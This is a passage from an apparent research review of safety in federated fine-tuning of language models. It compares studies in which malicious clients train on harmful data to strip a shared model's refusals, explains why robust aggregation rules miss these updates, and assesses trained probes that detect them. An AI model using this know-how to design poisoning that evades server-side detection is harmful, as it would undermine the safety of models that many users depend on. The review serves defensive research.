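Three of the ten clients were malicious. Three clients were picked at random in each of the 100 rounds, so about 29% of rounds had no attacker and about 18% had a majority of attackers. The scores below are from the version published at ICLR 2025. Because training started from the pretrained Llama2-7B, they show how much safety the model acquired. The last four columns are all from attacked federations and differ only in how the server combined the updates.

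| Benign data | Harmful data | Score | No attack | FedAvg | Krum | DnC | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | Rule | 82.88 | 49.81 | 55.38 | 55.96 | 46.92 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | MD-Judge | 66.15 | 25.96 | 27.88 | 25.38 | 25.00 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | Rule | 82.88 | 43.27 | 50.38 | 49.04 | 41.54 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | MD-Judge | 66.15 | 11.35 | 16.73 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
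| WildChat | BeaverTails | Rule | 79.04 | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 | 37.50 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | MD-Judge | 43.27 | 12.31 | 9.42 | 7.12 | 10.96 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | Rule | 79.04 | 30.58 | 39.04 | 45.58 | 30.78 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | MD-Judge | 43.27 | 5.78 | 7.89 | 9.04 | 6.35 |

Under FedAvg, the attack lowered the MD-Judge score by 31 to 55 points but hardly changed helpfulness. With LMSYS-Chat, the MT-1 score was 4.19 without an attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with one, so monitoring only the quality of ordinary answers would not have revealed the attack.

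Even one malicious client among ten did a lot of damage, lowering the Rule score from 79.04 to 54.81 with WildChat and BeaverTails. The attack also worked on Mistral-7B and in federations of 50 and 100 clients with the same share of malicious clients.

### Why robust averaging recovered little

Krum, DnC and FoolsGold are robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average with a method that a few bad updates should not be able to distort. The simplest such rule takes the median of each parameter. If three clients propose changes of +0.10, −0.10 and +0.50, the median is +0.10, and it would be the same if the third client had proposed +0.11. Krum keeps the updates closest to the others and drops a preset number. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the outliers along it. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, in case one attacker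 controls several of them.

None of the six rules that Ye and colleagues tried raised the MD-Judge score by more than 5.4 points, and several lowered it. Results on the Rule score were a little better. DnC raised it by 15 points with WildChat and MaliciousGen, more than the "at most 4%" in the paper's abstract, but still left the model more than 33 points below the federation without attackers. The effect also depended on the number of attackers. Compared with FedAvg, Krum and DnC lowered the Rule score by about seven points when one client in ten was malicious, but raised it by 17 and 21 points when two were.

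Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between what benign and malicious clients teach the model. In an ordinary attack on an image classifier, the malicious client labels cats as dogs, so its update conflicts with the other clients' updates. When clients fine-tune a language model, benign clients train it to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients train it to answer harmful requests in the same way. Both kinds of training push the model in similar directions, so the malicious updates do not stand out.

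One experiment tested this in a federation with two clients for each of five datasets, of which three were benign and two malicious. It compared the clients' updates at round 100 by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The malicious clients did not form a cluster, and Krum gave two benign clients a weight of zero.

The small number of clients per round may have contributed, since a median of three gives no protection when two are malicious. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Krum and DnC did little better in the larger federations.

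This explanation of why attackers are hard to find counts against the view that benign clients are safe. If learning to answer everyday questions changes the model in much the same way as learning to answer harmful ones, everyday training should also weaken refusals somewhat. The single-party experiments with harmless data found this effect. Ye and colleagues did not test this implication, and they responded to the failure of robust rules by repairing the aggregated model afterwards.

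### A detector trained on labelled updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, reached the opposite conclusion about whether a server can recognise malicious updates. They repeated the attack with the same datasets on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained a small classifier, which they call a probe, to tell malicious updates from benign ones.

The probe needs labelled examples. Before the real federation starts, the researchers simulate one in which half the clients are malicious and record the updates of the first ten rounds, together with which clients sent them. From each update they take the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first layer, string the numbers together and scale the result to length 1. With $\tilde{x}$ for this vector, the probe computes

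$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde{x} + c)$$

where $a$ and $c$ come from training and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An update with a score of at least 0.8 counts as malicious. Because of the scaling, the probe uses only the direction of an update and ignores its size.

Tao and colleagues turn these scores into a weight $w_i$ for each client in three ways:

- At step level, the probe scores the client's adapter after each of its ten local training steps. The weight is roughly the share of steps judged benign, with older rounds counting less.
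- At client level, the probe scores only the final update of each round, and the server averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part.
- At shadow level, the client trains a second adapter on the same data, which the server never adds to the shared model. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the steps, the weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, so one flagged step in ten roughly halves the client's influence and three reduce it to about 8%.

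The server then uses FedAvg with adjusted weights,

$$p_i = \frac{n_i w_i}{\sum_j n_j w_j}$$

and skips the round altogether if the average $w_i$ falls below 0.2.

The updates change as the shared model changes from round to round, and the probe's precision falls because it was trained only on early updates. The step-level and client-level versions therefore fix each client's weight after round 20. The shadow adapter addresses this drift by staying separate from the shared model and keeping a constant learning rate, so its updates continue to look like those the probe was trained on.

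The next table gives MD-Judge scores with three malicious clients out of ten. The column for robust rules shows the best result in each row among the rules compared, which include two newer ones, FLAME and LASA.

| Model | Benign and harmful data | No attack | FedAvg | Best robust rule | Step | Client | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 20.58 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
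| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat, BeaverTails | 53.85 | 7.88 | 7.69 | 52.50 | 54.81 | 51.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 75.77 | 12.31 | 15.38 | 74.42 | 78.08 | 79.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 5.77 | 5.96 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 67.12 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat, BeaverTails | 95.00 | 37.69 | 64.62 | 72.12 | 75.77 | 95.96 |
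| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 96.73 | 31.35 | 69.23 | 92.12 | 73.27 | 96.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat, MaliciousGen | 95.77 | 26.35 | 62.31 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

The shadow-level version came within 3.3 points of the federation without attackers in all eight cases. That is also about as far as screening can go. In the two WildChat federations with Llama, it caught every malicious step without a single false alarm, and MD-Judge still classified nearly half of the model's answers as unsafe. Those answers cannot be blamed on attackers who got through. (The paper gives no safety scores from before training, so it isn't possible to say whether the clients eroded the model's safety or just taught it too little.)

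On Qwen, the best robust rule recovered between 23 and 38 points, and with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, DnC did better than the detector's step-level and client-level versions. The failure Ye and colleagues reported on Llama2 therefore does not hold for every model. The Qwen figures for DnC, FLAME and LASA come from a later version of the paper by Tao and colleagues.

The detector has practical limits. Every client must start from the same random LoRA values as the probe's training runs, and a probe trained for one model may not work for another. The shadow adapter raises the memory needed from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. Each client trains its own shadow adapter, so the method also relies on malicious clients using the same data for both adapters. Tao and colleagues do not test a malicious client that uses different data.

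### When the training data changes

A detector trained once may also fail when a federation moves to new kinds of data. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) used federated learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on four safety topics in turn, including privacy and digital security, for 100 rounds each. Three in ten clients were malicious throughout. Before each new topic, they retrained the detector on labelled updates, but restricted how it could change to preserve its performance on earlier topics.

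For a layer of the detector with weights $W$, let $D$ be the change that training proposes, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the input directions that mattered on earlier topics. The detector adopts

$$W^{+} = W + D - (DU)U^\top$$

For any input $u$ made up of those directions, the terms after $W$ cancel out, so the layer's output is the same as before. The server also gives less weight to any part of a suspicious client's update that differs from how that part has usually changed.

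After all four topics, the average MD-Judge score was 95.98 with the adapted detector, 95.34 with the shadow-level method of Tao and colleagues, and 52.62 with FedAvg. The difference between the first two was larger after three topics (87.57 against 83.37), and their final scores were 91.43 and 90.39 when the topics came in a different order. Adapting the detector seems to help, but by the end of training most of the improvement over FedAvg came from having a trained detector, whether or not it was adapted.

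### Can a server tell the updates apart?

Ye and colleagues saw no clusters among the clients' updates, while Tao and colleagues report that benign and malicious updates are separable. Both can be right, because they examined different properties of the updates.

Cosine similarity compares whole updates and gives no extra weight to the differences that distinguish harmful data from harmless data. Suppose that every update has length 1, and that harmful data adds +0.1 in one direction where harmless data adds −0.1. The rest of the update, which reflects the subject, style and length of the answers, then makes up 99% of its squared length. If the cosine between these remaining parts is $c$, the cosine between the full updates is $0.99c + 0.01$ for two clients of the same kind and $0.99c - 0.01$ for an attacker and a benign client. Ordinary variation between clients would hide this difference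 of 0.02. But a probe that has learned the right direction would measure +0.1 or −0.1 and classify every update correctly.

The two studies also looked at different updates. Ye and colleagues compared Llama2 updates at round 100, whereas the other study trained its probe on changes to the first layer of newer models during the first ten rounds. Neither study applied the other's method to its own updates, so it is unknown how much each of these differences matters.

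Tao and colleagues support their claim partly with a plot in which the two kinds of update form separate groups. This is weak evidence because they made the plot with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to choose the view that best separates the groups. Each update contributes tens of thousands of numbers, so the method can find a separating view even for labels assigned at random.

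The detection rates on updates outside the probe's training set are much better evidence. On Llama3.1-8B, the step-level and client-level versions caught at least 97% of malicious cases but flagged between 2.5% and 18.3% of benign ones. The shadow-level version caught more than 99% of malicious cases and flagged at most 0.6% of benign ones. The percentages match a small sample of about 60 client updates per federation.

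The probe may be detecting the subject of the requests rather than whether the answers are harmful. In these experiments the malicious clients' data was full of harmful requests and the benign clients' data was mostly everyday conversation, so a probe could do well without using the answers. Ma and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the benign data included harmful requests with safe answers. The shadow-level detector was only 75.3% accurate when the first topic was physical and public safety, and the resulting model's MD-Judge score was 48.25, not far above the 41.26 for FedAvg. When digital security came first, the detector was 99.6% accurate. A server can therefore sometimes separate malicious updates from benign ones on the same topic, but a detector that appears perfect on one pair of datasets may do badly on another.

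### Screening when every client is benign

Ye and colleagues tested robust rules directly, without attackers. All ten clients held WildChat data, and FedAvg gave an MD-Judge score of 43.27. The six robust rules scored between 40.00 and 46.15, so the model answered at best 15 more of the 520 requests safely than with FedAvg, and at worst 17 fewer. Scores on the Rule metric also stayed within two points of FedAvg's. The robust rules therefore made no clear difference. However, the model was again a pretrained one, so the test doesn't directly show whether these rules would protect a model's existing refusals.

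There is a simple reason to expect that they would not. Suppose that each benign client's update is $e + d_i$, where $e$ is a change that all the clients share and that weakens refusals, and $d_i$ is whatever is peculiar to client $i$. The difference between two updates is

$$(e + d_i) - (e + d_j) = d_i - d_j$$

and $e$ has vanished from it. Krum chooses updates by their distances from each other, so it makes the same choice whether $e$ is zero or enormous, and then passes $e$ on in full. The median does the same, since adding $e$ to every update adds $e$ to the median. Robust rules can only remove what sets a client apart.

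Neither Tao and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report a run of their defence with benign clients only, so how trained detectors would behave in that case has to be inferred. Their probes are trained on updates labelled by the data that produced them, so an update from harmless data counts as benign even if it weakens refusals. A detector that works as intended will accept it. If the detector gives every client a weight of 1, the adjusted average is the same as FedAvg. If it gave every client the same lower weight, the weights would cancel out of the formula for $p_i$ and would have an effect only if their average fell below 0.2, which would stop the round. The extra check in *Safe-FCL* wouldn't help either, because it doesn't act on clients with a perfect safety score. It also learns what is normal from the updates of trusted clients, so it would treat any erosion of safety that those clients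 share as normal.

Screening might still help if some benign clients do much more damage than others. Springer and colleagues found that 100 selected Alpaca examples made a small model far more harmful than 100 random ones, and a client that happened to hold such examples could stand out. To detect that client reliably, the server would probably need a probe trained on labels for how much each update weakened refusals, not whether the data was harmful. The server would also need access to each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents, and excluding the client would lose benign data that the federation was set up to use.

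## How safe models are when every client is benign

Several studies of malicious clients also tested federations in which every client is benign, as baselines for their defences. These baselines provide more direct evidence on whether federated fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals than single-party experiments do, although the studies were not designed to answer that question.

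### The measurements

Most of the baselines in the table below come from the two attack studies that used chat logs. Ye and colleagues ran the Llama-2 and Mistral federations, and Tao and colleagues ran those with Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The last row comes from *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) and is the only one whose starting models are known to have been aligned. Where a cell holds two numbers, the first is the Rule score and the second the MD-Judge score, both on AdvBench.

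| Starting model | Clients' data | Clients | Rounds | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | LMSYS-Chat | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 82.88, 66.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | WildChat | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 79.04, 43.27 |
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Half LMSYS-Chat, half CodeAlpaca | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 60.00, 42.12 |
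| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | missing | 50 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 77.12, 55.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | missing | 100 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 79.23, 54.62 |
| Mistral-7B, version missing | LMSYS-Chat | 10 | 100 | Rule | missing | 89.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version missing | LMSYS-Chat, run 1 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 90.77, 75.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version missing | LMSYS-Chat, run 2 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 90.58, 75.77 |
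| Llama-3.1-8B, version missing | WildChat, run 1 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 84.81, 53.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version missing | WildChat, run 2 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 82.31, 52.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, version missing | LMSYS-Chat, run 1 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 97.69, 96.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, version missing | LMSYS-Chat, run 2 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 97.50, 96.73 |
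| Qwen2.5-7B, version missing | WildChat, run 1 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 97.31, 95.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, version missing | WildChat, run 2 | 10 | 100 | Rule, MD-Judge | missing | 97.69, 95.77 |
| Four chat models | MedQA or MetaMathQA | 15 | 20 | Attack success rate | under 4% | missing (plotted only) |

No row has a number both before and after training, so none of them gives a value for erosion.

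Tao and colleagues tested each benign dataset against two harmful ones and reported a baseline each time. The baselines have no malicious clients, so the harmful data plays no part and the two baselines for each benign dataset should repeat the same experiment. They differ by up to 2.50 points on the Rule score, or 13 of the 520 answers, and by up to 1.16 points on MD-Judge. A difference of two or three points between other rows, including the difference between 50 and 100 clients, therefore means little.

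The larger federations scored 10 to 12 points lower on MD-Judge than ten clients did on LMSYS-Chat, but Ye and colleagues do not state which data the larger federations used. Even if it was LMSYS-Chat, the model would have seen each example less often. With three clients per round, a run that goes through ten clients' data almost ten times goes through 100 clients' data less than once. The drop could come from the choice of data, the number of clients or how often the model saw each example.

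### What the final scores can and cannot establish

Even without a starting score, a final score limits how much safety the model can have lost. No model can start above 100%, so

$$S_0 - S_T \le 100 - S_T$$

Qwen2.5-7B's lowest MD-Judge score after training was 95.00 out of 100, so federated training can have lowered its score by at most 5 points, whichever version of the model Tao and colleagues used. This is fairly strong evidence that benign federated fine-tuning does not always erode refusals, but it covers only one model and two sets of chat logs, and the logs may themselves contain refusals.

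For Llama-3.1-8B the same limit is too loose to help, since it allows a loss of up to 47 points on MD-Judge. Interpreting this model's scores depends heavily on whether training started from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version, which Tao and colleagues do not specify. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, measured the instruction-tuned version before any federated training, and phrase matching classified 99.6% of its AdvBench answers as safe. If Tao and colleagues started from that version, their Rule scores of 82.31 to 90.77 would mean that training with benign clients lowered safety by 9 to 17 points. If they started from the pretrained version, the same scores would probably be an improvement. They seem somewhat more likely to have used the pretrained version, because they built their set-up on that of Ye and colleagues, but this is a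 guess.

The Llama-2 federations started from the pretrained model, so their scores cannot show a loss of safety alignment. Even a score from before federated fine-tuning would be hard to interpret. A pretrained model may respond to a harmful request by continuing the text, for instance with three more similar questions. The Rule score counts such an answer as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrase, while MD-Judge may count it as safe because it contains no harmful help. The two scores could start far apart and then move in opposite directions as the model learns to follow instructions.

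### Refusals in the chat logs

After 100 rounds on ordinary chat logs, the pretrained Llama-2 model used a refusal phrase in about four out of five answers to harmful requests. It probably learned this from the logs, which can contain harmful requests that a chatbot declined, even if nobody added them on purpose. Ye and colleagues count such exchanges as benign data and do not report how many their clients held. Even a small share could matter. If 3% of each client's 500 examples were refusals, ten clients would hold 150.

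The federation with coding data fits this explanation. Ye and colleagues replaced half of each client's LMSYS-Chat examples with CodeAlpaca, a public set of programming instructions that presumably contains almost no refusals. The Rule score fell by 23 points and the MD-Judge score by 24. However, the code itself may also have reduced safety. In single-party experiments, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning on code raised the attack success rate of Llama-2 and Mistral models. A federation with 250 chat examples per client and no code would help separate the two effects, but Ye and colleagues did not run one.

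An experiment with Alpaca in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) also fits these findings. The safety score was only 38.5 when clients trained on everyday instructions without added safety examples. The paper notes that research on federated alignment typically assumes that clients do some safety training, which may be why so few studies have tested clients whose data contains no refusals.

The number of refusals is a weaker explanation for the difference between LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. On Llama-2, the two models used refusal phrases almost equally often, with Rule scores less than 4 points apart, but their MD-Judge scores are 23 points apart. The WildChat and coding-mixture models have nearly equal MD-Judge scores, 43.27 and 42.12, although the WildChat model used refusal phrases in 79% of its answers and the other model in 60%. If the logs taught the models to be safe, LMSYS-Chat and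 WildChat must have differed in what followed the refusal phrases, and not only in how many there were.

Llama-3.1 shows the same pattern, with an MD-Judge difference of 22 or 23 points between the two logs. On Qwen2.5 the difference is only about one point, probably because Qwen already refused reliably, or needed very little data to learn to, so the choice of log hardly mattered. If so, its high scores are weak evidence about the quality of the logs.

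Llama-3.1 was safer after training on LMSYS-Chat than on WildChat, but it was also less helpful, with MT-1 scores of 2.72 and 2.90 after LMSYS-Chat and 4.17 and 4.16 after WildChat. A model that gives thin or evasive answers to everything will also give less help with harmful requests. Neither group tested whether the models from its benign federations refuse harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety may be general unhelpfulness.

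Researchers could test how much the logged refusals matter by replacing every example that contains one, among the 5,000 that the ten clients hold, with an ordinary example and training again. If the refusals were the source of the safety, both scores should fall sharply. Both datasets are public, so the test would mainly require one more training run on each.

### Apologies that do not refuse

On WildChat, the Llama-2 model's Rule score was almost 36 points higher than its MD-Judge score. Of the 520 answers, 411 contained a refusal phrase, but MD-Judge classified only 225 as safe. MD-Judge therefore classified at least 186 of the 411 answers with a refusal phrase (45%) as unsafe. Ye and colleagues describe their benign WildChat federations as having high safety, which is true only of the Rule score.

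Some of these answers may be safe ones that MD-Judge misclassified. If it made errors as often here as on HarmBench, and every error was a safe answer marked unsafe, they would account for about 85 answers and leave about 100 unexplained. The gap also shrank to 8 points when the researchers trained the aggregated model further on generated safety examples, almost entirely because the MD-Judge score rose. MD-Judge could therefore recognise this model's refusals once the model had learned to give better ones.

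More likely, most of the gap arose because the model had learned to apologise without learning to refuse. For example, it might write that it cannot condone breaking into a neighbour's wifi network and then list the steps. The prefix test by Guo and colleagues makes this plausible, because forcing a refusal phrase restored safety much more fully in the model with 10,000 safety examples than in the one with 256. A refusal phrase seems to lead to a refusal only if the model has seen enough complete refusals. A pretrained model that learned to refuse from a few thousand chat examples would resemble the model with 256.

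The gap depends on the chat log as well as the model. With WildChat it was 36 points for Llama-2 and 30 or 31 for Llama-3.1, about twice as large as with LMSYS-Chat (17 and 15). For Qwen2.5 it was never more than 2.3 points. WildChat may contain more conversations in which the chatbot adds a warning and then helps, but neither study checked the logs for this.

Both studies also scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer, and this third measure gives yet another ranking. Higher scores are better. Without attackers, Llama-2 scored −1.72 after LMSYS-Chat and −1.63 after WildChat, so the WildChat model did slightly better even though MD-Judge rated it much less safe. The reward model is sensitive to harm, since its scores fell to between −2.73 and −3.62 when malicious clients took part. But it probably also gives higher scores to fluent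 and detailed answers, which WildChat seems to teach better. Someone would have to read a sample of the 186 answers to know how dangerous they are.

The Rule score alone could therefore miss a loss of safety alignment. If an aligned model began to apologize and then help instead of refusing, it would keep a high Rule score while becoming much less safe.

### Federations that start from an aligned model

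The experiments by Li, Ngai and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They used four safety-trained chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The clients trained on either multiple-choice questions from medical board exams (MedQA) or worked maths problems (MetaMathQA). Unlike chat logs, such data is unlikely to contain refusals. In every round, all 15 clients trained for 50 steps each on batches of four. An OpenAI model judged the answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks.

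The researchers ran this federation with zero, one and five malicious clients. Before training, every model had an attack success rate below 4%. They plot the later rates for the runs without malicious clients but give no values, and their comments are about the attacks. They write that the rates rose "especially" when malicious clients took part, which suggests that the rates may also have risen somewhat without such clients, though it's unclear by how much.

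Another experiment in the same study gives indirect evidence about the effect of benign clients. Twelve benign and three malicious clients trained Phi-3.5-Mini for 20 rounds, and the server combined their updates in several ways. The attack succeeded when the server used a plain average. In three cases, however, a robust rule kept the attack success rate close to its starting value, apparently because it removed most of the malicious clients' influence. The remaining effect came largely from the benign clients. ClippedClustering, one of the two rules that achieved this, limits the size of each update and groups similar updates together.

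| Benign clients' data | Rule for combining | Accuracy on that task | AdvBench attack success | JailbreakBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | MedQA 56.9%, MetaMathQA 80.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| MedQA | Plain average | 64.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| MedQA | DnC | 63.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| MedQA | ClippedClustering | 63.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| MetaMathQA | Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 36.1% |
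| MetaMathQA | ClippedClustering | 81.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

With the medical data, the model learned almost as much as under the plain average and lost no measurable safety. With the maths data, the attack success rate rose by about two points. Any remaining malicious influence should have raised these rates, so the benign clients alone probably reduced safety by no more than this. These are among the best available measurements for an aligned model in a nearly benign federation, and they suggest that harmless federated training can leave refusals almost intact.

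These results do not settle the matter, because the robust rules may have protected the model from benign clients too. Limiting the size of updates keeps the model closer to its starting point, which tends to preserve safety. With the maths data, the model also learned less under ClippedClustering than under the plain average. Exam questions are also narrow data, and learning to answer multiple-choice medical questions may not affect how a model responds to a request for malware. The study did not include everyday instruction data such as Alpaca, which did the most to establish the problem in single-party experiments.

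In another experiment by the same group, three malicious clients took part in about the first five rounds and raised the attack success rate to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench. Nine benign clients with medical data then continued training without them for about five more rounds. The rates did not change significantly, so benign training did not restore the refusals that the attack had removed. The experiment does not show whether benign training would have removed intact refusals.

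Noh and Baek measured safety before and after federated training of an aligned model, but their data wasn't benign. Their 20 clients trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 50 rounds, and the share of AdvBench answers that were safe fell from 99.6% to 72.5%. About 30% of each client's examples were harmful answers. The rest were acceptable answers to the same kind of provocative question, so even the harmless part of the data was unlike ordinary instructions. The MT-Bench score also fell from 6.8 to 2.7, so training damaged the model in general. These results don't show how much safety the model would have lost without the harmful answers. *FedDetox* has the same limitation, because its clients' data contains toxic text.

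### An experiment that would isolate federated erosion

A decisive experiment would start from one aligned chat model and score it before any training. The clients' data should meet the stricter definition that Guo and colleagues use, under which a benign dataset contains no harmful content and no examples of refusals. The researchers would then train three versions of the model on this data:

- a single-client version, trained by one client on its own examples and repeated for every client, because some clients' data may do much more damage than others'
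- a central version, trained by one party on all the clients' examples together
- a federated version, trained by all the clients with FedAvg

Let $S_C$ and $S_F$ be the safety rates of the central and federated versions after training. The extra erosion caused by federation is then

$$(S_0 - S_F) - (S_0 - S_C) = S_C - S_F$$

A study could measure the effect of federation without the starting score, which cancels out, but it could not show whether either version had become less safe than the original model. If $S_0$ is 98%, $S_C$ is 85% and $S_F$ is 90%, harmless data made both versions less safe, and federation made the drop 5 points smaller.

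The amount of training is hard to equalize across federated, central and single-client training. In Ye and colleagues' federation, three clients train in parallel in each round, so over a whole run the participating clients take 3,000 steps in total, but the shared model passes through only 1,000 steps in sequence. Central training could match this with 1,000 steps on batches of 48 or 3,000 steps on batches of 16. The experiment should include both, because Kim and colleagues found that batch size affects how much safety a model loses. It should also compare the versions when they have learned the task equally well. A client training alone for 1,000 steps on batches of 16 would go through its 500 examples 32 times, compared with fewer than ten times in the federation.

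Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds. The largest difference between the paired runs of Tao and colleagues, 2.50 points, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8. With that much variation and five runs per version, a difference of less than about 2.3 points between the central and federated averages could easily be due to chance. A single run of each could not detect an effect smaller than about 5 points.

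The data and the scoring also need variety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work which found that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety most, so an experiment with only one dataset could find a large effect or none because of that dataset's format. The WildChat results are a good reason to score answers with a classifier as well as phrase matching, and to have people read the answers on which the two disagree. Testing each version on harmless requests that look dangerous would show whether it stayed safe only by refusing too much.

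Researchers have already done much of this separately. For the benchmark *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), the company Sherpa.ai fine-tuned models for medical and financial questions in three ways, at single institutions, centrally and by federated learning, with the same training budget, starting models and data preparation. The federated models were nearly as accurate as the centrally trained ones and more accurate than those trained at single institutions. The benchmark measured accuracy, communication and memory, but not safety. If any of the starting models were aligned, running AdvBench on them before and after training would provide most of the missing comparison.

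Li, Ngai and colleagues have run federated training on aligned models with only benign clients. Publishing the values behind their curves would fill the most important gap in the table with almost no extra work. Others could also repeat the runs, because the code is in Blades, an open benchmark suite. Guo and colleagues have run central training on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Alpaca and include scores from before training, but each figure comes from only two runs. None of these studies trains the same aligned model on the same harmless data in all three ways and measures its safety each time.

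## Whether averaging client updates reduces the damage or accumulates it

Averaging client updates cancels changes peculiar to individual clients, so the shared model could lose less safety than a client training alone. But averaging also keeps changes the clients share, and each round starts from the result of the last, so small losses in refusal behavior could add up. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the damage is common to the clients, and none of the federated studies measured that for an aligned model.

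### The arithmetic

Take a single direction in the space of weights and count movement along it as positive if it weakens refusals. As in the argument about robust rules, client $i$'s update is $e + d_i$, a shared part plus a part peculiar to that client, which here has mean zero and variance $v$. If the $d_i$ are independent and the server averages $K$ clients equally, the average update is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e+d_i) = e + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i$$

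Averaging leaves the shared part of the updates unchanged. The sum of the $d_i$ has variance $Kv$, and dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$, so the average of the $d_i$ has variance $v/K$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared part is 0.3 and the peculiar part has a standard deviation of 1. If the peculiar parts follow a bell curve, about 38% of single clients would strengthen refusals. Averaging over 100 clients leaves the expected movement at 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation of the peculiar part to 0.1, so almost every average update weakens refusals. After 10 rounds the shared part has reached 3.0, while the peculiar part, which also partly cancels between rounds, has a standard deviation of only about 0.32.

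Averaging can still reduce the expected damage. In the approximation by Springer and colleagues, the loss of alignment grows with the square of the movement in either direction. After $T$ rounds the expected square is $T^2e^2 + Tv/K$, where $e$ is the mean movement per round, $v$ is the variance of one client's movement, and $K$ is the number of clients averaged. Averaging over more clients shrinks only the second term.

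| Rounds | One client per round | 100 clients per round | Reduction from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 10 | 19.0 | 9.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 901 | 10% |

Averaging reduces the damage a great deal in early rounds but very little in later ones, because the shared term grows with the square of the number of rounds and eventually outweighs the other term, which grows only linearly.

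The example relies on several assumptions:

- The shared part is the same in every round.
- Each client's peculiar part is new in every round. A clinic that always trains on the same 500 letters will probably push the model in a similar direction each time. If the same 100 clients took part every time and their peculiar parts never changed, the leftover 0.1 would grow to 1.0 after ten rounds, not 0.32.
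- All clients have equal weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the variance falls only to $0.46v$, about what two equal clients would achieve.
- The server averages the updates exactly, which simple LoRA systems do not do.
- Only one direction matters. Guo and colleagues found that even harmless examples chosen for low conflict with safety did serious damage, so scattered movement in many directions may also weaken refusals. Averaging would then help more than the example suggests, because scattered movements tend to cancel.

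There is some reason to expect the shared part to be positive. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes the conflict between task and safety gradients as a persistent "push" away from safe behaviour, though its evidence comes from fine-tuning by a single party. If most clients' tasks push this way, averaging will not remove the push, for the same reason that it does not remove the skills the clients are trying to teach.

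### The argument that small losses compound

Oh and Bui argue that alignment erosion can build up over a federated run. Local training slightly lowers a model's compliance with a behavioural constraint, the server averages the degraded models, and the next round starts from that average. A loss of one AdvBench answer per round would be far too small to notice between two rounds, but over 100 rounds it would add up to about 19 percentage points. Oh and Bui ran no experiment, and they describe the links between their failure modes as influences, not guarantees.

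The argument is plausible, but compounding is not specific to federated learning. When one party fine-tunes a model, each training step also starts from the result of the last. In federated learning, however, the server usually cannot see the local models' answers, so safety losses may build up unnoticed.

The losses also need not stay the same size. Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate over the 100 rounds along a cosine curve, starting from 0.00005. If the curve ended near zero, the learning rates would add up to about half the total for a constant rate of 0.00005. Learning may also slow down. In *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B on instruction data. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.86 to about 3.80 in the first round, reached roughly 3.90 by the third and then declined. If damage to refusals followed the same pattern, most of it would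 come early, and multiplying the first round's loss by the number of rounds would greatly overstate the total.

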